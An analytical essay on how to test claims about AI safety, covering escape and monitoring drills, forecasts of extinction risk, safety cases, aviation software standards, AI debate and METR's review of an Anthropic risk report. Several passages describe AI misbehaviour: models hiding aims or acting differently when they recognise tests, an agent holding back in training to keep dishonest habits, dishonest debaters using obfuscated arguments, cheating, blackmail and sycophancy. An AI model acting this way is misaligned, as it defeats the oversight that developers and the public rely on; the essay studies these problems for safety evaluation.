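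In a passage quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments. The second claim is clearly false, but the argument above requires only that the earlier experiments differ from the critical case in some way that matters.

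*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* recommends making the untested step much smaller. One way to start is to break the claim about control into parts that can fail safely:

- When developers tell a model to escape from a copy of their systems, it fails at least 99% of the time.
- Monitors notice at least 95% of these attempts within a minute.
- In drills, staff can shut down every copy of the model within an hour.
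- Safety methods designed for one generation of models also work on the next.

The remaining part is the assumption that the first system able to win will behave as the weaker ones did. Nobody can safely test this directly. But the failure of any of the parts is a good reason not to build a stronger system yet.

### "The model suffers"

A language model might write that it is suffering simply because it learned from text by people who were. A denial is weak evidence too if developers trained the model to give one. Researchers can test related claims, such as whether the model gives up rewards to avoid certain tasks, or whether its reports about its internal states change when researchers alter those states. But a model might pass these tests without feeling anything, or fail them and still feel something. Inferring suffering from the results requires a theory of which physical processes produce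 experience, and no such theory is generally accepted. We can infer suffering in other people and animals partly from their similar bodies and shared evolutionary history, but a language model has neither in common with us.

### Making "this model shares human values" testable

Someone who makes this claim first has to say which model they mean, whose values, and what "shares" means. Suppose they choose one released version and a survey of adults in ten countries, and use only moral questions on which at least 95% of respondents agree. "Shares" could then mean several things:

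| Testable claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the majority's answer to at least 90% of new dilemmas | Swindlers can also predict what people will condemn |
| When asked for its own view, it disagrees with a random respondent no more often than two respondents disagree with each other | It may say what people like to hear |
| When testers change one detail, such as whether someone consented, its answers change in the same direction as people's in 90% of cases | Testers vary only the details they think of |
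| In office tasks where cheating would help, it cheats less than once in 1,000 cases | It may act differently when it has more power or thinks nobody is watching |

The claim about changed details comes from an idea Großmann mentions, that a model should make the same decisions as people and reach them in the same way.

One of these claims can be true while the other is false. A model might predict 97% of the majority's answers but cheat in one office task out of 50. Such a model would understand human values well without acting on them reliably, and the original wording would hide this difference. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model cheats in fewer than one task in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without cheating.

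Limiting the survey to questions with wide agreement also leaves out many of the questions people care about most, such as abortion, on which a model can't share everyone's view.

Even if all four claims are true, they leave open whether a model *should* copy values that most people hold, given that majorities in the past approved of things most people now condemn. They also leave open what the model would do if no one could stop it, and whether it cares about anything or only acts as if it did. Someone who says the tests miss what "shares" really means may be right, but should be able to describe an observation that would change their mind.

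### Can anyone check a probability of extinction?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

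Hubinger's estimate is clearer than many because it specifies an event and a period, but nobody will ever be able to check it. If AI kills everyone by September 2036, nobody will be left to compare the estimate with the outcome. If it doesn't, he will have given that outcome a probability of up to 90%. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have given it 99.9%, so survival would favour the lower estimate over a 10% one by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11.

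A forecaster's record on many questions is much easier to check. The Brier score takes the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It squares these differences and averages them. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an example with two forecasters:

| Did it happen? | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
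|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| no | 30% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| no | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | **0.075** | | **0.145** |

A did better overall, although B did better on the last question. With only four questions this could easily be luck, but with several hundred it would probably reflect skill.

Using such a record as evidence about extinction requires assuming that skill at ordinary questions carries over to questions about extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no evidence it does. They also think a good record can hide a tendency to overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below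 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events with a wide range of probabilities, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a habit by observation. That goes too far, because researchers could test a forecaster on rare events alone. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance. If those estimates are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. If the true probabilities are nearer one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates the probability of those kinds of event, but not that they exaggerate the probability of extinction.

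The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on whether skill at forecasting other questions carries over to AI risk. It asked 169 people for forecasts on a wide range of questions. The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress but were about as accurate overall. For example, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

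Another approach is to look for earlier events on which the two sides disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people did this. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This commits both sides to changing their estimates if the evidence goes against them, though it can't show who is right about 2100.

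A single number also hides how much the forecaster knows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking instead for three numbers that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it supports no catastrophe, and how much the forecaster doesn't know. An estimate of 10% could then mean 0.1, 0.9 and 0, or 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9. In the second case, the forecaster has little evidence either way, and new research could change the estimate a lot. The three numbers are also judgements, so they don't make the estimate checkable, but policymakers can use them to see whether more research is likely to help.

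Hubinger's estimate is best read as an informed opinion rather than a measurement of the risk. It is a good reason to examine his arguments.

### Are arguments for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods produce systems with alien preferences, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that no observation seems to count against this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developers trained it to seem friendly, but they cite misbehaviour in their favour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. Such a plot would fit the facts, but it isn't plausible without specific evidence.

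S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no known model could take over, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. This is coherent, but if hostile and friendly systems would both behave well for now, good behaviour can't count against the theory, and its supporters need another kind of evidence.

Counting only the cases where misbehaviour appears is not a fair test of a theory that predicts it. Suppose the theory gives a certain kind of misbehaviour a 20% chance of appearing, and a rival theory gives it 10%. Seeing the misbehaviour doubles the odds in favour of the theory, so not seeing it must lower them, in this case to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, of their previous value. Anyone who counts blackmail by a model in an experiment as support for the theory should therefore count its absence in later models as evidence against the theory, though possibly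 weaker evidence.

The two sides also disagree about what the known cases show. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are human, not alien. S.K. points to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals as a more alien example, and adds that human drives are not reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide. That seems right, because for safety it matters more whether a system would do serious harm than whether its motives resemble ours.

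*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable but points out that this doesn't make them wrong, even though its author expects people to solve alignment by gradual improvement. Strictly speaking, the prediction of catastrophe is falsifiable, since people could build a superintelligence with current methods and survive. But this experiment could kill everyone, and even if people survived, a supporter could always say that the system was still waiting for its chance.

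The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. If training tends to produce unintended aims that models hide, their behaviour in obvious tests and in well-disguised ones should diverge as they get better at recognising tests. Safety training that worked on one generation should also fail more often on the next. Pessimists and optimists could both say in advance how large they expect these effects to be. Neither result would settle what a superintelligence would do, but years of failed predictions would be a good reason to trust the theory less.

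### "Alignment is going well"

Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. This claim about past models is testable. But the claim that alignment is going well can become as hard to refute as the theory they criticise. If good behaviour counts as evidence that alignment works, and every discovered failure counts as evidence that finding and fixing failures works, then nothing could count as evidence that alignment is going badly.

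Optimists can avoid this by making predictions beforehand. A developer could predict that outside testers who search just as hard will find fewer serious failures in its next model than in the current one, and that no failure it has declared fixed will reappear. If either prediction failed, the developer would have to admit that alignment was going worse than it thought.

Even if both came true, they would be about models that people can correct. Anyone who says alignment is going well should therefore say which systems they mean. Hubinger, for example, calls the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports, but he says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to do it.

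## What evidence to demand for each kind of claim

People who agree that a claim about AI matters may still disagree about how much evidence it needs. In 2018 and 2019, AI alignment researchers argued about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to require mathematical proof. Those in favour of proof wanted to prove narrow supporting claims, such as limits on how often a learning system makes certain errors. They did not expect anyone to prove that "this AI will be beneficial", but with the narrower proofs, the case for safety would depend on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

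### Do high stakes require proof?

The case for proof starts from the premise that a rough argument that an AI system is dangerous is enough reason to leave it switched off, but switching it on takes a much stronger argument that it is safe. Supporters of proof think tests on today's systems can't provide that stronger argument, because a system that understands its own training may fail in ways that weaker systems never did. They would rely instead on mathematical analysis, which can cover cases that nobody has observed.

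Their opponents have three main replies. The first is that people often have good reason for confidence without a proof. Passengers board planes confident that they will get to their seats, though they have neither proved it nor found it out by trial and error. The second is that milder failures with the same cause will probably come before serious ones, so developers can notice the problem and fix it. This depends on developers fixing the cause and not just the symptom. The third is that companies may deploy the systems before anyone finishes the proofs.

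An example from the debate illustrates the third reply. Suppose people have to say whether heads or tails came up more often in 21 flips of a fair coin. They can build a simple machine that misreports 1% of the flips, or try to build a perfect one that has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. They will be right about 97% of the time with the simple machine, and 75% of the time if they try for the perfect one and guess when it isn't ready. But if they can postpone their answer until the perfect machine works, they should wait. Much of the disagreement about proof is therefore about whether anyone can make AI companies wait for it.

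The two sides also disagreed about how much a proof would reveal. A bridge can shake itself apart if the wind pushes it at its natural rate of swinging, an effect called resonance. An engineer who had never heard of resonance could still discover it by trying to prove the bridge stable, because it follows from the equations of motion. The sceptics answered that such an engineer might also have left the relevant forces out of the model. Both points are right. With a proof, the engineer no longer has to think of everything that could go wrong, but still has to check that the forces in the model are right, which is easier to investigate but requires measurements.

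Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, later revisited the debate in a comment on her essay *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*. She still favoured theory, and as far as she could tell, none of the main participants had changed their minds much.

People need more confidence in a system when the stakes are high, but that confidence doesn't have to come from a proof. If the required failure rate is one in a billion, testing alone can't realistically show that a system meets it, as aviation engineers found. A proof can help a great deal in that case if its bridging premises are reliable. If they aren't, it may provide less confidence than a long record of use. If nobody can write the specification, requiring a proof amounts to banning the system. A ban may be the right policy for superintelligence, but people who want one should argue for it openly.

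### What to ask of a proof

Suppose a company says it has formally verified that its AI agent cannot make unauthorised payments. A buyer should ask who checked the theorem's wording, what is in the trusted base, and whether the proof covers the program the company actually runs.

The people who check the wording should be different from those who wrote it. A good exercise is to give them only the formal statement and ask them to describe in plain English what it allows. If they say it allows any payment once a manager has approved *some* payment to the same recipient, the company has proved the wrong thing.

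The company should publish the trusted base as a list, with the evidence for each item. "We assume the processor follows its manual" is a reasonable entry if someone has compared the chip with the mathematical model on millions of instructions. "We assume users don't share passwords" is much less reasonable, and a buyer may decide the guarantee is worth little if that assumption is false.

Engineers can check that the proof is about the program that is running by comparing file fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that almost certainly change if the file changes. If the running program's fingerprint differs from the proved program's, the theorem may not apply. Every update needs a new proof, or an argument that the old one still covers the changed program.

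### What to ask of a test

The number of tests limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim, by the rule of three. But 3,000 ordinary requests may reveal little about what a determined attacker could do, so a buyer should also ask how hard people tried to make the system fail.

Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain by searching separately and comparing their results. This is a better measure than hours of effort, because testers can spend hundreds of hours trying the same few ideas. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The teams have found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 200, with about 153 still to find.

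This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher than the estimate. Developers can learn more by planting flaws. If testers find 18 of 20 planted backdoors and no others, developers have much better evidence than if testers had only reported finding none. It is still weak evidence about backdoors unlike the planted ones.

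The tests should also resemble real use, and the developer should say how this was checked. If the model may be able to recognise tests, the report should state how well people or other models can tell the test conversations from real ones. A developer that hasn't measured this should limit its claim to behaviour in tests.

Independence depends partly on money, since a tester who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. It also depends on who chose the tests, who saw the raw results, and whether the tester can publish without the developer's permission. An outside tester with little access may miss things that staff know. Ideally, an outside tester has nearly as much access as staff and can say publicly what the developer withheld.

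### What to ask of a forecast or a judgement

A forecast about a stronger model is much better evidence if the developer made it before seeing the result. It should give a range narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page 1% to 3% of the time. If the measured rate is 8%, the forecasting method has failed, and the developer shouldn't use it to justify later models. The developer should also give all its forecasts to someone else before testing. Otherwise it could make twenty predictions and later mention only the five that came true.

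Some claims will still depend on judgement, such as the claim that a remaining risk is small enough to accept. For these, people can ask for written reasons, the names of the judges and a rule for handling disagreement between them. Others can then look for mistakes in the reasoning, check the judges for conflicts of interest and, in time, examine their track records.

When reviewers disagree, the rule for combining their estimates can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a company will release a model only if the risk of a serious accident is below 1%, and five reviewers estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. The company could release the model if it used the median, 0.5%, but not if it used the mean, about 4.3%. If it chooses between these rules after seeing the estimates, it can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

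Taking the middle estimate ignores a reviewer who may have noticed something the others missed, while taking the average lets one eccentric reviewer block almost anything. The middle estimate seems reasonable when a mistake would be easy to reverse. If the mistake would be permanent, the company should at least find out why one reviewer's estimate is so much higher before going ahead.

### How aviation lets proof replace some tests

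Aviation has had to combine proofs with tests for years. Its main software standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software by how bad a failure would be, from level A, where it could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The standard lists objectives for how developers write requirements, build the software and check it, but it sets no failure rate for the software to meet. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, someone other than the person who did the work has to check 30 of the 71.

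The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The developers have to write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the proof method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they also have to show that it holds for the compiled machine code. Airbus used proofs in place of tests on small units of some A380 flight software before the supplement came out.

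Developers who replace tests with a proof also need another way to find unintended code. When engineers run tests based on the requirements, they record which parts of the code run. Code that never runs may be left over from an earlier version or do something that no requirement mentions. A proof that a program meets its requirements wouldn't necessarily reveal such code, so DO-333 calls for separate checks that the requirements are complete and that there is no unintended code.

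The finished program must still be tested on the actual flight computer, because a proof based on a model of the computer can't show that the model is right. Proof and testing each catch errors the other can miss, so combining them is a good principle for AI as well.

These rules don't protect against a bad requirement. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered the software. The software did what its designers had specified, so a valid proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

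AI companies could adopt much of this for the ordinary code around a model, such as a program that controls payments. It is harder to apply to trained networks, because engineers following DO-178C trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and no one can trace "never deceive the user" to particular weights. The rule that a proof may replace a test only if it serves the same purpose would still be useful.

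### Safety cases

Developers of an AI product usually need several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common safety case format made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence might be a test result, a formal proof, expert opinion or a record of use. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, so a bridging premise belongs there.

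For the AI assistant that reads confidential files, the main claim might be "this version is unlikely to leak a customer's secrets during the next six months". The company could support it with four smaller claims:

- The program that controls network access never sends a file out. A proof supports this, together with evidence about the hardware and the operating system.
- The assistant rarely reveals secrets in its ordinary replies. Tests on replayed customer conversations support this, if next month's conversations will be similar.
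- The small updates planned for the period won't make leaks much more common. Forecasts that came true for earlier updates support this.
- The remaining risk is acceptable. Named people made this judgement and gave their reasons.

The parts also show where more work would help. Suppose the company thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the proof's premises are false, a 1% chance that the tests missed an important kind of leak, and a 5% chance that an update will cause a problem. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 6.1%, whether or not they are independent. A perfect proof would lower that limit by only 0.1 percentage points, so the company should work on the updates.

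### What is wrong with current AI safety cases

AI companies have begun to include safety cases in their safety policies, partly because dangerous industries have long used them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept that history but argue that alignment researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. If they are right, the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is weak evidence that the AI version works.

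Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system, and they keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not merely because none crashed in tests. For an AI model, such decisions might include leaving information about weapons out of the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read.

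This is a strong objection to a case that consists only of clean test results, but a weaker one to AI in general, because nobody yet knows which training decisions reliably produce a safe model. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker wing will be, but a developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model and test it to see the effect. Still, a record of these decisions would help reviewers, for instance by showing whether the developer had trained the model on the tests it later passed.

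Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in a published template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The template goes straight from the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack to the evidence, with no argument connecting them. It needs an argument for why failing the chosen tasks shows that the model would also fail at attacks nobody has tried. Without one, the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if all of it is accurate.

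A safety case can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They were therefore looking for support for what they already believed. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development.

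One way to counter this bias is to require a "risk case", the best argument that the system is *dangerous*. The 2024 proposal *Safety Cases* recommended reviewing one alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history doesn't show using both is a bad idea. Courts hear both sides to counter a similar bias, and AI companies have stronger incentives than most to believe their own case.

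Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases suit systems that engineers build to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company may also build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. For many tasks there is no reliable record of the right answers, so developers can only argue that the AI is no worse than the people or system it replaces. That comparison is useful only if someone has measured how well those people or that system did.

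Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases that update automatically as new test results and usage data arrive, with separate bodies to check and store each version. This would help with a model that changes every few weeks. But software can update a number much more easily than an argument. The system can flag a rise in leaks, but if customers start to use the assistant for something new, a person has to notice that the old tests no longer represent real use.

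### A worked case: AI debate

The most developed attempt to combine a theorem with tests in an AI safety case concerns debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements in support of different answers to a question, after which a human judge decides who won. The hope is that the judge can reach the right answer even if the question is too hard for a person alone, because it is easier to refute a lie than to maintain one.

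Their theorem is about an idealised version of this. For example, a judge might want to know whether the first player can always win a game of 50 turns with two possible moves each turn. The game can go about 10^15 ways, far too many for the judge to examine. But the judge can have one debater play each side and look only at how that game ends. If the first player has a winning strategy, a perfect debater on that side will win whatever the opponent does. Otherwise a perfect opponent will win, so the judge can tell from one game whether the first player has a winning strategy.

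Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with a modest amount of time can settle any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who hears only one side can settle questions in the class NP, for which a correct "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters argued for different digits and chose the pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but a sentence can mislead a judge in more ways than a pixel can.

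#### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, but real ones have limited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this with an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw neither debater can locate.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number has no factors except 1 and itself. The honest opponent knows this is false because a quick calculation shows whether a number has other factors without finding them, but the judge can't follow that calculation. The dishonest debater divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe. The opponent has to challenge one at random and will probably pick a true one, so the dishonest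 debater wins.

If the judge rejects any argument that the opponent insists has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat every long argument, including the sound ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, and the estimator no longer has to find the flaw.

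Under the new rules, an honest prover's sound argument could look doubtful. If an argument needs 1,000 independent steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. The theorem therefore requires a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence may be stable if losing a few of them wouldn't matter. With a stable argument, the honest side can win using about as much computing as its opponent.

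#### From the theorem to a safety case

The 2025 safety case sketch by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving applies debate to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. The sketch makes four main claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest during use because its training continues, and the company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

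The theorem supports only part of the second claim. It shows that an honest strategy can win, but the safety case also requires that training has produced such a strategy. The table divides the argument into smaller premises.

| Premise | Status | How to support or check it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest debater with a stable argument can win at a reasonable cost | proved | the 2025 theorem, for its idealised game |
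| The questions the agent works on have stable arguments | partly testable | try questions whose answers people already know |
| Judges are usually right about the small claims they see | testable | use claims whose truth will come out later |
| The agent played as well as it could in training | partly testable | search for better moves that it avoided |
| An agent that debates well is honest in its research | partly testable | repeat a random sample of its experiments |
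| Continued training keeps it honest | testable | track the error rate during use |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | testable for known kinds of sabotage | let a team try to do damage with that many errors |
| The judges' values are the right ones to train on | neither | reasons and named judges |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | neither | a decision rule fixed beforehand |

The premise that the agent plays well in training is the most worrying testable premise. An agent that wanted to keep a dishonest habit could do so by never trying the honest moves that training would reward, since training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. The sketch therefore calls for guarantees that the agent explores enough, but leaves how to get them to further research. Researchers can train a model to hold back deliberately and test whether their methods detect it, but a model that learned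 to hold back by itself might do it differently.

The premise about judges also needs a lot of support. In Engels and colleagues' projections, weaker models judged debates involving much stronger ones barely better than chance. Those debates didn't use the prover–estimator rules, and the judges were models rather than people, so the result doesn't refute the sketch, but it does show that nobody should assume the premise holds.

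Buhl and colleagues fairly present their work as a sketch with open problems. For now, it is mainly useful for deciding what to investigate. For example, if judges turn out to be wrong about 20% of the small claims, the argument fails at a known step, and a better theorem about debate wouldn't repair it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), which shows how these standards apply in practice.

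METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

Someone can consistently accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. For example, they might think an engineer's calculations for a bridge are poor but still agree that it will hold a bicycle, because a bicycle is light. They should not conclude that it will also hold a lorry.

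METR's doubt about the methods affects how much anyone can learn from the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report of this kind would find a low risk 95% of the time if the risk really was low, and 70% of the time if it was high. A finding of low risk would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.36 (0.95/0.7). To make such a finding more convincing, a developer has to show that its methods would have detected a dangerous model, which it could do by training a model with a known hidden aim and asking a separate team to assess it with the same methods.

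Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, such as not helping attackers, but then the public needs a reviewer who has seen those details and is free to say whether they strengthen or weaken the company's claims.

An argument from limited ability is one of the easier kinds to test. Evaluators can ask a model to carry out the steps of a harmful plan and measure how often it succeeds, though they have to assume that it is trying. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if their aims stay the same. Anthropic therefore can't simply reuse its claim about July 2026 for its next model. If that model can do what the earlier ones couldn't, the company will need much better evidence about its safeguards or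 its training, since neither was METR's main reason for agreeing with the claim.
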